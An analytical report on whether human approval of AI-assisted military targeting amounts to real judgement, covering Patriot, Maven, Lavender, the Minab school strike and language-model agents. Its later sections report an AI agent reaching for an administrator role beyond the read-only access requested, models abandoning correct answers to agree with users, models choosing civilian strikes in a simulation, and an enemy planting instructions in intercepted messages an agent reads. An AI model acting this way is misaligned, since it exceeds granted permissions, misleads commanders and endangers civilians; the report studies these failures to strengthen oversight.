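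A person often can't control such an engagement step by step. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles needs more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides, and that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. Suppose ten missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs twelve seconds to check each one. She can check only five in that time, so under management by consent nobody fires at the other five.

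Weighing the harm from mistakes can also favour automatic fire. US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That record was better than not firing at all if a wrong shot was less than four and a half times as bad as a missile let through. A ballistic missile that hits a crowded barracks can kill dozens of people, while one of the wrong shots killed two people and the other killed one. A commander could defend automatic fire with those numbers, though eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate of wrong shots.

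But crews usually had other options besides not firing at all. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and waiting for part of it would probably have been enough. The case for automatic fire is strongest when the target looks like nothing else in the sky and there is no time to check. It was weaker for the supposed anti-radiation missile, which had the same flight profile as a descending jet.

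The number of friendly aircraft also matters. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friends, even though one wrong engagement in about 20,000 flights would be an excellent error rate for most machines. The share was high because genuine targets were rare, which is also why most of the launcher detector's alerts were false. With only nine genuine targets, the error rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 flights for 99 per cent of engagements to be against the enemy. The board recommended giving operators more control and improving identification and communication.

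It might have helped to use automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, in a sector where no friendly aircraft were flying, and to require consent for everything else. Hawley mainly criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. After the war, the U.S. Army reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. Hawley adds that the Army changed the chain of command to increase oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications.

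The immediate response to the F/A-18 shootdown had been simpler. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which held operational control over the Patriot units, withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defence. They could then fire only when Air Force controllers specifically authorised a shot, which would often take too long against a ballistic missile. In effect, this took Patriot out of the war without any change to its software. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

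## How recommendations come to be treated as authorised actions

A commander can approve a strike without having judged it, and the written order will look as valid as if they had. This can happen in three main ways. The software may propose more strikes than anybody has time to examine. A command may decide in advance to accept whatever the software produces. Or the uncertainty in an identification may be dropped as it passes between systems and offices, so that a "possible" reaches the commander as a "target". Wartime reporting from Somalia, Gaza and Iran is relevant to all three, but much of it comes from unnamed officials, and the armed forces have released few of the records needed to check it.

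### Seventeen seconds an item

Suppose a system puts forward 5,000 items a day and one officer has to approve or reject each one. She would have about 17 seconds per item if she worked all 24 hours, and less than six in an eight-hour shift. At the bridge, 17 seconds is long enough to read "Enemy armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" and glance at the picture, but not to call the patrol that can see the vehicle.

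The number of mistakes she lets through is:

wrong approvals = N × e × m

Here N is the number of items, e is the share of them that are wrong, and m is the share of the wrong ones that she misses. A higher volume raises N and also leaves less time per item, which tends to raise m. The table uses invented values for e and m.

| Items a day | Seconds for each | Share wrong (e) | Share of errors missed (m) | Wrong approvals a day |
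|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 | 5% | 30% | 15 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 5% | 80% | 200 |

Five times as many items produce thirteen times as many wrong approvals. To get back to 15 wrong approvals a day at the faster pace, the developers would have to cut the share of wrong items from 5 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent. A system can therefore become much more accurate and still cause more mistaken strikes than before.

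If the officer approves the items she has no time to read, she also turns management by consent into something close to management by exception, because an item goes ahead unless she happens to notice a fault.

The result depends on staffing as much as on software. If each item needs half an hour, 5,000 items take 2,500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 250 people. Armed forces have run targeting staffs of that size, but the new systems are attractive partly because they need fewer people. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), rated the performance of a 20-person targeting team using AI above that of the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a ten-hour shift, 20 people would have 2.4 minutes for each of the 5,000 items.

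### Processed, accepted and struck

The figure of 5,000 comes from accounts of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and trains software to find objects in drone and satellite images. The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which shows those detections on one screen with many other kinds of data. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a book about the project. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports her account that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude.

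"Process" very probably does not mean "strike" here, although Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that relays an excerpt from the same book, gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the numbers of targets that American forces hit each day. The United States used Maven in the Iran war from the first day, 28 February 2026, when it struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 342 a day, or one-fifteenth of 5,000, and even the first day's total was only about a fifth of 5,000.

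So 5,000 is better understood as the number of candidates the system can handle. Some may be detections that an analyst dismisses at a glance. Whitworth's figure of 1,000 "targeting decisions" an hour, which Airwars also reports, explicitly included dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Dividing the seconds in a day by 5,000 gives the time one person would have per candidate, not the time a commander spends on each strike.

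At 342 strikes a day, a single approver working round the clock would have just over four minutes for each. The actual time may differ, because several people share the work and planners had prepared many of the targets before the war began. Nobody has published how long approvers spent on the strikes.

The most direct evidence that a high volume of recommendations can weaken judgement comes from an army artillery targeter, who told Manson that he was sceptical of the system at first but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had picked them. This closely resembles what we would expect from the reliance experiments when an aid is usually right. But it is one man's account, and it doesn't include the share of potential targets he rejected or the share that were wrong.

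It also matters what "accept" did. According to GZERO Media, much of the acceleration is in finding and fixing targets, before anyone authorises a strike. If so, the targeter was probably nominating objects rather than ordering anybody to fire, and the harm depends on what the people after him did. An "accept" that meant only "worth a look" can do a lot of damage if the next office reads it as "verified". Suppose 1,000 wrong candidates go to three reviewers in turn, each of whom would miss 30 per cent of errors when working alone. If all three check independently, 27 errors get through. If the second and third assume that the first has already checked, and don't check again, 300 get through.

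In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the systems had largely done what their programmers intended, but the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told him that armed forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If Feldstein is right, the systems recommend targets to meet that objective, without considering whether striking them helps to win the war. A reviewer could check every identification perfectly and still not have assessed whether the strikes would help.

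### Somalia before and after Maven

If a larger flow of candidates weakens approval, civilian deaths might rise. In November 2026, The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published an investigation that looked for such a rise in Somalia, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). US special forces there received Maven's software in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. The first, second and fourth rows below come from counts in a second-hand summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

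| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Faster and less careful approval could produce both increases.

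The rules for US strikes in Somalia also changed in March 2017, when the Trump administration designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026) writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes, moved approval from the White House down the chain of command, and reduced the required certainty about civilian casualties. Each of these changes would be expected to increase the number of strikes, and the last would also be expected to make them deadlier, whether or not the military used software.

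The comparison is weaker still because the looser rules applied for about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" column mixes two sets of rules. A better test would compare those nine months with the two years that followed, though the earlier period would then contain few strikes. Maven's share of the work is also unknown. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation that Airwars published, notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used the algorithms remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes anywhere used them.

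Airwars compiles its death counts from official statements, news reports, social media and internal military documents, according to The Intercept's (2020) article on the group's Somalia database. The counts are minimums, and they can rise when local reporting improves as well as when more people die.

According to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

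The investigation found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. The finding fairly challenges those claims, but the data could hardly have shown a reduction in harm even if there had been one, because the rules were changing and the AI-assisted strikes were not marked. The data are consistent with Maven having raised the death toll, lowered it or made no difference.

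### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, the main allegation is that commanders made it policy to accept the software's output. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. In it, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system, also called Lavender, that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. According to this testimony, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct, and the army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists.

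One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Airwars repeats his statement that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources told Abraham that the check often consisted of making sure the target was a man.

This testimony is a poor example of overwhelming volume, though it is often cited as one. The officer may have had a great deal of other work, but reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. His account makes more sense if the command had already decided that the list was good enough and had left him almost nothing to decide, in which case more time would have changed little.

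Checking a sample of several hundred names is a sensible way to measure the accuracy of a whole list. If 90 per cent of 400 sampled names are correct, the true figure is probably between 87 and 93 per cent. The result doesn't show which other names are wrong, and on a list of 37,000 people, an error rate of 10 per cent means 3,700 people wrongly marked. A sample can justify using the list to decide whom to investigate. To justify attacking each person on it, somebody would also have to accept those 3,700 errors in advance, which is a value judgement that sampling cannot settle. The 10 per cent also excludes relatives and neighbours who would die in a strike on a correctly identified man.

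A list's average accuracy can also hide how unreliable its lowest-scoring names are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list of 37,000 names contains 3,700 errors, and that the 10,000 names with the highest scores are correct 97 per cent of the time. Those 10,000 include 300 errors, so the other 27,000 include 3,400. About one in eight of the lower-scoring names is wrong, against one in 33 at the top. Something similar happens whenever a command lengthens a list by accepting lower scores. One of Abraham's sources said that the numbers changed all the time, depending on where the army set the bar for counting somebody as a Hamas operative. If the army moved the bar after the sample was taken, the 90 per cent figure no longer described the list in use.

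Commanders also give standing authority in air defence, but there they define the class of targets by features such as speed and direction, so they can work out beforehand roughly what it will include. When the class is everyone who scores above a threshold, the commander has no such description of it. Its members change when developers retrain the software or an officer lowers the threshold, even though the commander's approval stays the same.

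The other well-known Israeli system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. The Israeli military wrote on its website in 2023 that the system produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the aim is for them to match the analyst's own identifications completely. A match supports the recommendation if the analyst worked independently, but if she saw the recommendation first, it may show only that she followed it. A manager who treats disagreement as a fault will encourage her to follow it.

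Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. People did not necessarily reject the other half on their merits, since a shortage of aircraft would also leave targets unattacked.

The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions.

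Both accounts of the checks could be true, because the military was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. But the accounts conflict on whether the software scored people at all. The Guardian reported a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find members of armed groups, which gives the officers' version some support. The talk concerned an earlier campaign, so it shows that the military had such techniques but not how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

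Later reporting also disputes that officers approved targets in 20 seconds, and emphasises the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The two explanations call for different remedies. If haste was the problem, m was too high, and more reviewers or a minimum review time would help. If commanders had knowingly accepted a high e, a careful reviewer who followed the policy would have approved the same names. The testimony about the changing threshold and the arithmetic of the officer's day both point towards the second explanation. But the Israeli military has published neither review times nor thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

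### From "possible" to "target"

A commander who has time and applies a strict standard can also approve an action wrongly if the record no longer includes the uncertainties. A detection is particularly easy to read as more certain than it is, because something must have triggered its display.

During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. According to Shabibi, the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

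The software's detection of a vehicle may have been correct. Whether the people inside were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi was a separate judgement, which could hardly be made from the image alone. The commander may have had other evidence, or may have inferred hostility because the vehicle was 300 metres from the raid. The public account doesn't show which, so the case illustrates how little may separate detecting a vehicle from treating it as a target, but doesn't prove that the commander skipped anything.

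More is known about the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The most detailed accounts come from Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

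The school stood on land once part of a military compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

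The analyst's doubt stayed in another system and never reached the commander, and neither did any warning that the classification was old. In this report's terms, "Guard Corps facility" was an analysis that had been reasonable on the evidence of one year, but by 2026 people were treating it as information about the present.

The older a record of a military site is, the more likely it is to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of military sites turn to civilian use each year. After ten years without correction, a list of 1,000 military sites would include about 96 civilian ones, compared with about 10 if somebody had checked the list a year ago. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data for Syria were in fact 10 or 20 years old. When the US military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones took more than a year. A date beside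 each classification would at least show staff which entries to check first.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Linking systems in this way means fewer transfers, and so fewer places for a remark to get lost. But if the software receives a wrong classification without the remark that contradicts it, putting everything on one screen makes the wrong entry look more complete.

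### What AI did at Minab

Early coverage focused on whether Claude had chosen the school. Baker (2026) argues in *Kill Chain* that this was the wrong question, because the targeting ran on Maven and hardly anybody was discussing it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled the entry for the school.

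The reporting does establish that people misclassified the site before the software was involved, and that people failed to correct the error. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that, soon after the strike, former officials blamed stale data that humans maintained. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise concludes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school.

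According to officials involved in the investigation, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, including checking how each target fitted the operation's objectives, but Maven had already cut much of that work to several minutes before this war. The incorrect entry therefore reached the recommended list with less human handling than it would once have had.

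The officials also say that some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If both accounts are true, the staff were dangerously relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. They may then have taken the site's appearance on the recommended list as confirmation of its classification, when the list only repeated that classification.

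A slower process might not have saved the school. Staff had reviewed the building several times in quieter years and never updated the entry. But those reviews didn't come days before a planned strike, when there is most reason to ask for a new picture. If a specialist had spent an hour examining the site in February, the play markings on the ground might have been enough to show that it was a school.

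There were also fewer people to check targets. The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm teams, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Volume did matter here, and the military had cut the number of reviewers just before it increased the number of targets. One person working ten hours a day for all 38 days would have had less than two minutes for each of the 13,000 targets, while the old team of ten would have had more than 17.

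US doctrine offers another safeguard, an optional process called target vetting, in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence, any disagreement about what a site is, and any new images. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether commanders started the vetting process. If they did, the reason it failed needs explaining, because vetting should reveal a disagreement over what the site was.

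UN investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what the site was before attacking it. According to the Los Angeles Times, they believed this "went beyond negligence". Their finding concerns what people owed the children in the building, and it would stand however much of the list the software had made.

AI was probably a contributing factor rather than the origin of the mistake. It left people less time to notice the error, and some of them believed it was checking for errors itself. This account relies on officials whose names and full report are not public, and who may have their own reasons for blaming software, colleagues or budget cuts. The evidence for the outdated entry is stronger than the evidence for over-reliance on AI, because satellite pictures independently show the school's conversion.

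Software might also have caught the mistake. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these had already found some anomalies. CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Comparing each target with a public map could be a simple way to find a school. Such a check lowers m, provided that staff don't look less carefully because they know it exists. No published results show whether staff become less careful.

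### When an approval counts as a judgement

The Pentagon answers most of these concerns by saying that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI helps staff process large amounts of information quickly, while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Bot Mutiny quotes a broader claim from Palantir, which told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them.

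Nothing in the reporting on Somalia or Iran contradicts Cooper's statement, and nobody has shown that Maven ordered a strike. But the statement is about who had the authority, and the concern is how that person used it. The targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was also a human making a choice in Cooper's sense.

A more useful standard is whether the approver would have answered differently if the evidence had been different. An approval was a judgement if the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse, and would probably have refused the same proposal if the evidence had shown a school. Investigators can test this, at least in part.

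The best way to measure m, the share of faulty proposals that approvers accept, is to plant errors. Testers could add 100 proposals with known faults to a realistic exercise and count how many the approvers accept. If they accept 40, m is about 40 per cent, give or take ten percentage points. The test has to be run in an exercise because nobody should plant false targets in a live system. People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the true figure in war is probably higher.

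Ordinary records can also set a lower limit on m, because an approver can't have caught more errors than the number of proposals she rejected. If r is the share she rejected, m is at least 1 − r/e. For example, if an independent check finds that 10 per cent of proposals were wrong and she rejected 2 per cent, she missed at least 80 per cent of the errors, and more if some of the proposals she rejected were good. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that an approver is missing errors unless e is also known. If only one proposal in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.5 per cent of them.

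Review times are weaker evidence of careful checking than they seem. An officer who has studied the site all week may need only twenty seconds, and a window may stay open for ten minutes because the approver has left the desk. It would help more to know whether the approver opened the latest picture, saw its date, consulted a source that the software had not used, and ever sent a proposal back with a question.

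Tracing how a recommendation came to be treated as an authorised action requires a record of where AI was involved, and sometimes there is none. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped to identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

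Those answers are hard to reconcile. If the military can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't rule out that this one did, and it can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI. That weakens any official claim that AI makes targeting more accurate. The NGA already has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, which would remedy part of the problem. The label would have to stay with the product when an analyst copies its contents into a target file, or it will disappear as the remark about the school did.

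For Minab, much of the necessary evidence may already be in the Pentagon's investigation, which officials say has been nearly complete for months. It could establish who last opened the site's record before the strike, whether the screen showed how old the classification and pictures were, whether commanders ordered the optional vetting, and whether the person who approved the target could have learned of the 2019 remark. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but it is unclear how much of the report the public will see.

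## Language models and agents: when the same system advises and acts

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of a word, based on the text before it. It can turn a camera log, an intercepted call and a patrol report into one readable paragraph, which makes it attractive to a busy headquarters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that suppliers advertise such models for writing briefings, draft reports and explanations. The US military already uses some of them inside Maven.

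Older military software used different formats for track reports and orders, but a language model writes both in ordinary sentences. It also produces every sentence by the same process, whether it is repeating a sensor log or filling a gap with wording that is common in similar texts. The reader therefore cannot tell from the style whether a statement came from the log or was filled in.

### One paragraph about the bridge

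Suppose an officer asks for a summary at 14:08 and receives this:

> An enemy armoured vehicle is holding at the east end of the bridge and preparing to cross. It will reach the far bank by 14:25. Artillery is the best way to stop it, and Battery B is ready to fire two rounds at 14:12.

The position comes from the camera, but "enemy", "armoured" and "preparing to cross" are judgements. "Is holding" describes the present, though the last picture is two minutes old. The forecast omits its probability, and "best" is used without stating the objective. The last clause is the most worrying, because "Battery B is ready to fire" might be a report about the battery, a proposal, or a sign that the software has already sent the battery a message.

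Here is the same paragraph with the kinds separated and the missing details filled in.

| Kind | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Observation | The thermal camera on drone 3 registered a heat source at the east end of the bridge at 14:02. |
| Information | An object six metres long stood there from 14:02 to 14:06, the time of the last picture. |
| Analysis | It is probably an enemy armoured vehicle (80 per cent, from its outline only), if no friendly vehicles are on this side of the river. |
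| Prediction | If nobody interferes, it may cross by 14:25; 24 of the last 40 vehicles that stopped here crossed that quickly. |
| Recommendation | To keep it off the far bank, artillery ranks first and a closer look second; the ranking ignores damage to the bridge. |
| Proposed action | Battery B, two rounds, this grid reference, 14:12, if the commander approves. |
| Authorised action | None. Nobody has ordered a strike, and the software has sent nothing to Battery B. |

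This version is about three times as long, so an officer with 17 seconds might not finish it. But if she only needs to know whether anything has happened yet, she can go straight to the last row.

A language model that writes its own labels can put a guess in the "information" row, or write "the commander has approved" when no approval has been given. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the first two rows from the camera's and tracker's records, and the last row from the system that stores orders.

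Summaries can also drop doubts that the source stated clearly. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to turn limited findings into general ones, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Intelligence reports differ from scientific papers, and newer models may do better.

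Even a modest chance of dropping a qualifier matters when one headquarters summarises another's summary. If each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping "from its outline only", the phrase is still there after three summaries only about half the time.

### Asking a leading question

A model's answer can also depend on what the user seems to want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to agree with their users. The assistants often withdrew correct answers when users questioned those answers. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings, and raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

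Those models are old, but developers are still working on the problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 note in which OpenAI announced that it was making one version of GPT-6 less flattering. But flattery is a matter of tone, and the note doesn't include a figure for how often the model changed a factual answer to please someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer already thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle is hostile. She asks, "Can you confirm it's hostile?" The model answers yes for 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 70 per cent of others, so a yes raises the probability only to 84 per cent. If she instead asks, "What is it?", and the model answers "hostile" for 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 20 per cent of others, that answer raises the probability from 80 to 95 per cent. Both replies might read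 equally well, but the second is much better evidence. An officer who has already formed a view should therefore word the question so that it doesn't reveal that view.

### Ninety simulated crises

So far the model has only described and advised. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models choose when their choices take effect. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, and another program summarised what had happened before the next turn.

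Half of the actions were strikes, five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 thirty times each, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
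| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama and Gemini were the only two models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes.

If every country used all its choices, a run would contain 252 actions, and random choices would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided such targets strongly but not reliably. The civilian strikes were concentrated in certain runs, and each model averaged about five in the runs that had any. The models differed in how often they started attacking civilian targets, but much less in how many they attacked afterwards. An average of 0.9 civilian strikes per run can obscure this pattern of many runs with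 none and a few with several.

Drinkall also scored the harm that each strike on a dual-use or civilian target might cause, from 5 civilian casualties for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each score is the average of only three past attacks, so the trend is more useful than the exact values. It isn't clear whether the models chose more harmful strikes because the exchange had grown longer or because the war had worsened. Human players might also have escalated, but the study had none for comparison.

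The menu named every target, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model will choose to attack civilians, not whether it can recognise them, and a good score would not have prevented the error at Minab. Nobody could reject a choice before it took effect, so the results are evidence about how many bad proposals a model might make, but not about how many a commander would approve.

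Drinkall presents the results as an illustration and warns that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The results came from general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and those models are no longer new. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Another way to test a model is to give it openly unlawful orders and count how often it refuses, as Mavi and colleagues did in 2025. Drinkall objects that this test misses legal grey areas. A model that would refuse to shell a hospital might, for example, readily recommend destroying a bridge that civilians also use.

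### The same words with a different recipient

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are other programs it can start. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes how this works. The developer gives the model a list of tools. The model then generates a message and often specifies its recipient. If the message is addressed to the user, it appears on the screen. If it is addressed to a tool, the software carries out the instruction, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn.

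A language model makes a tool call by addressing a message to a tool. If it writes "Battery B, prepare two rounds for this grid reference" only to the officer's screen, nothing happens, but if it addresses the same words to a messaging tool, the crew starts loading. The two outputs may differ only in one field, which the officer never sees.

Engineers often separate read-only calls, which fetch something, from calls that change something. At the bridge, an agent might make these:

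| Call | What it changes | Can anybody undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the latest drone picture | Nothing outside the computer | No need |
| Ask an ally's database about the vehicle | The ally learns which bridge is of interest | No |
| Move the drone closer | The camera leaves its last subject, and the driver may hear it | Partly |
| Mark the track "hostile" on the shared map | Other headquarters see an enemy | Yes, but some may already have acted |
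| Tell Battery B to prepare | The crew loads and aims | Yes, until somebody orders fire |
| Send the order to fire | Shells are in the air | No |

The second call is formally read-only, but the question itself reveals information. OpenAI lists even a simple web request as a side effect if it contains sensitive data. The fourth call changes only one word in a database, but it could do more damage than moving the drone. A designer therefore has to sort calls by who will see or act on the result, as well as by whether they alter a file.

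Text that an agent fetches may also contain instructions. An enemy who knows that an agent reads intercepted messages can send one with an instruction to move the drone away. Under OpenAI's rules, text from tools has no authority by default, but a revision in October 2025 allowed models to give some of it implicit authority when that fits what the user wants. This helps an office worker who asks an agent to follow a checklist, but it is risky when an enemy can write to the source.

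Software often has the technical access to do more than anybody has permitted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it. A similar error could occur at the bridge if a developer let an agent read the battery's ammunition count through an officer's account that could also send fire orders. The agent would then be able to order a strike, although the officer had permitted only a query and the commander had authorised nothing. The simplest remedy is to give the agent an account that can't send orders.

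### Ninety-seven per cent

The usual safeguard is to ask the user before making a tool call that changes something. According to Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could generally read files without asking but might stop to ask before modifying or moving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

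According to Anthropic, users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 hired professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier had let through.

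Those last figures also show how little a second check can add. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught about 5 per cent of them, so using both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Officers might not do as badly. The testers were working in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and nothing bad could happen to them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of the prompts with the classifier. Still, the experiment is large and the decline over a session is steep, so it would be unwise to assume that officers would be immune to it.

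Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People probably think harder about plans because they see fewer of them. Plans are also probably more often a matter of taste, so rejecting one may simply mean "do it differently". The gap therefore doesn't prove that people are better at finding dangerous steps in a plan.

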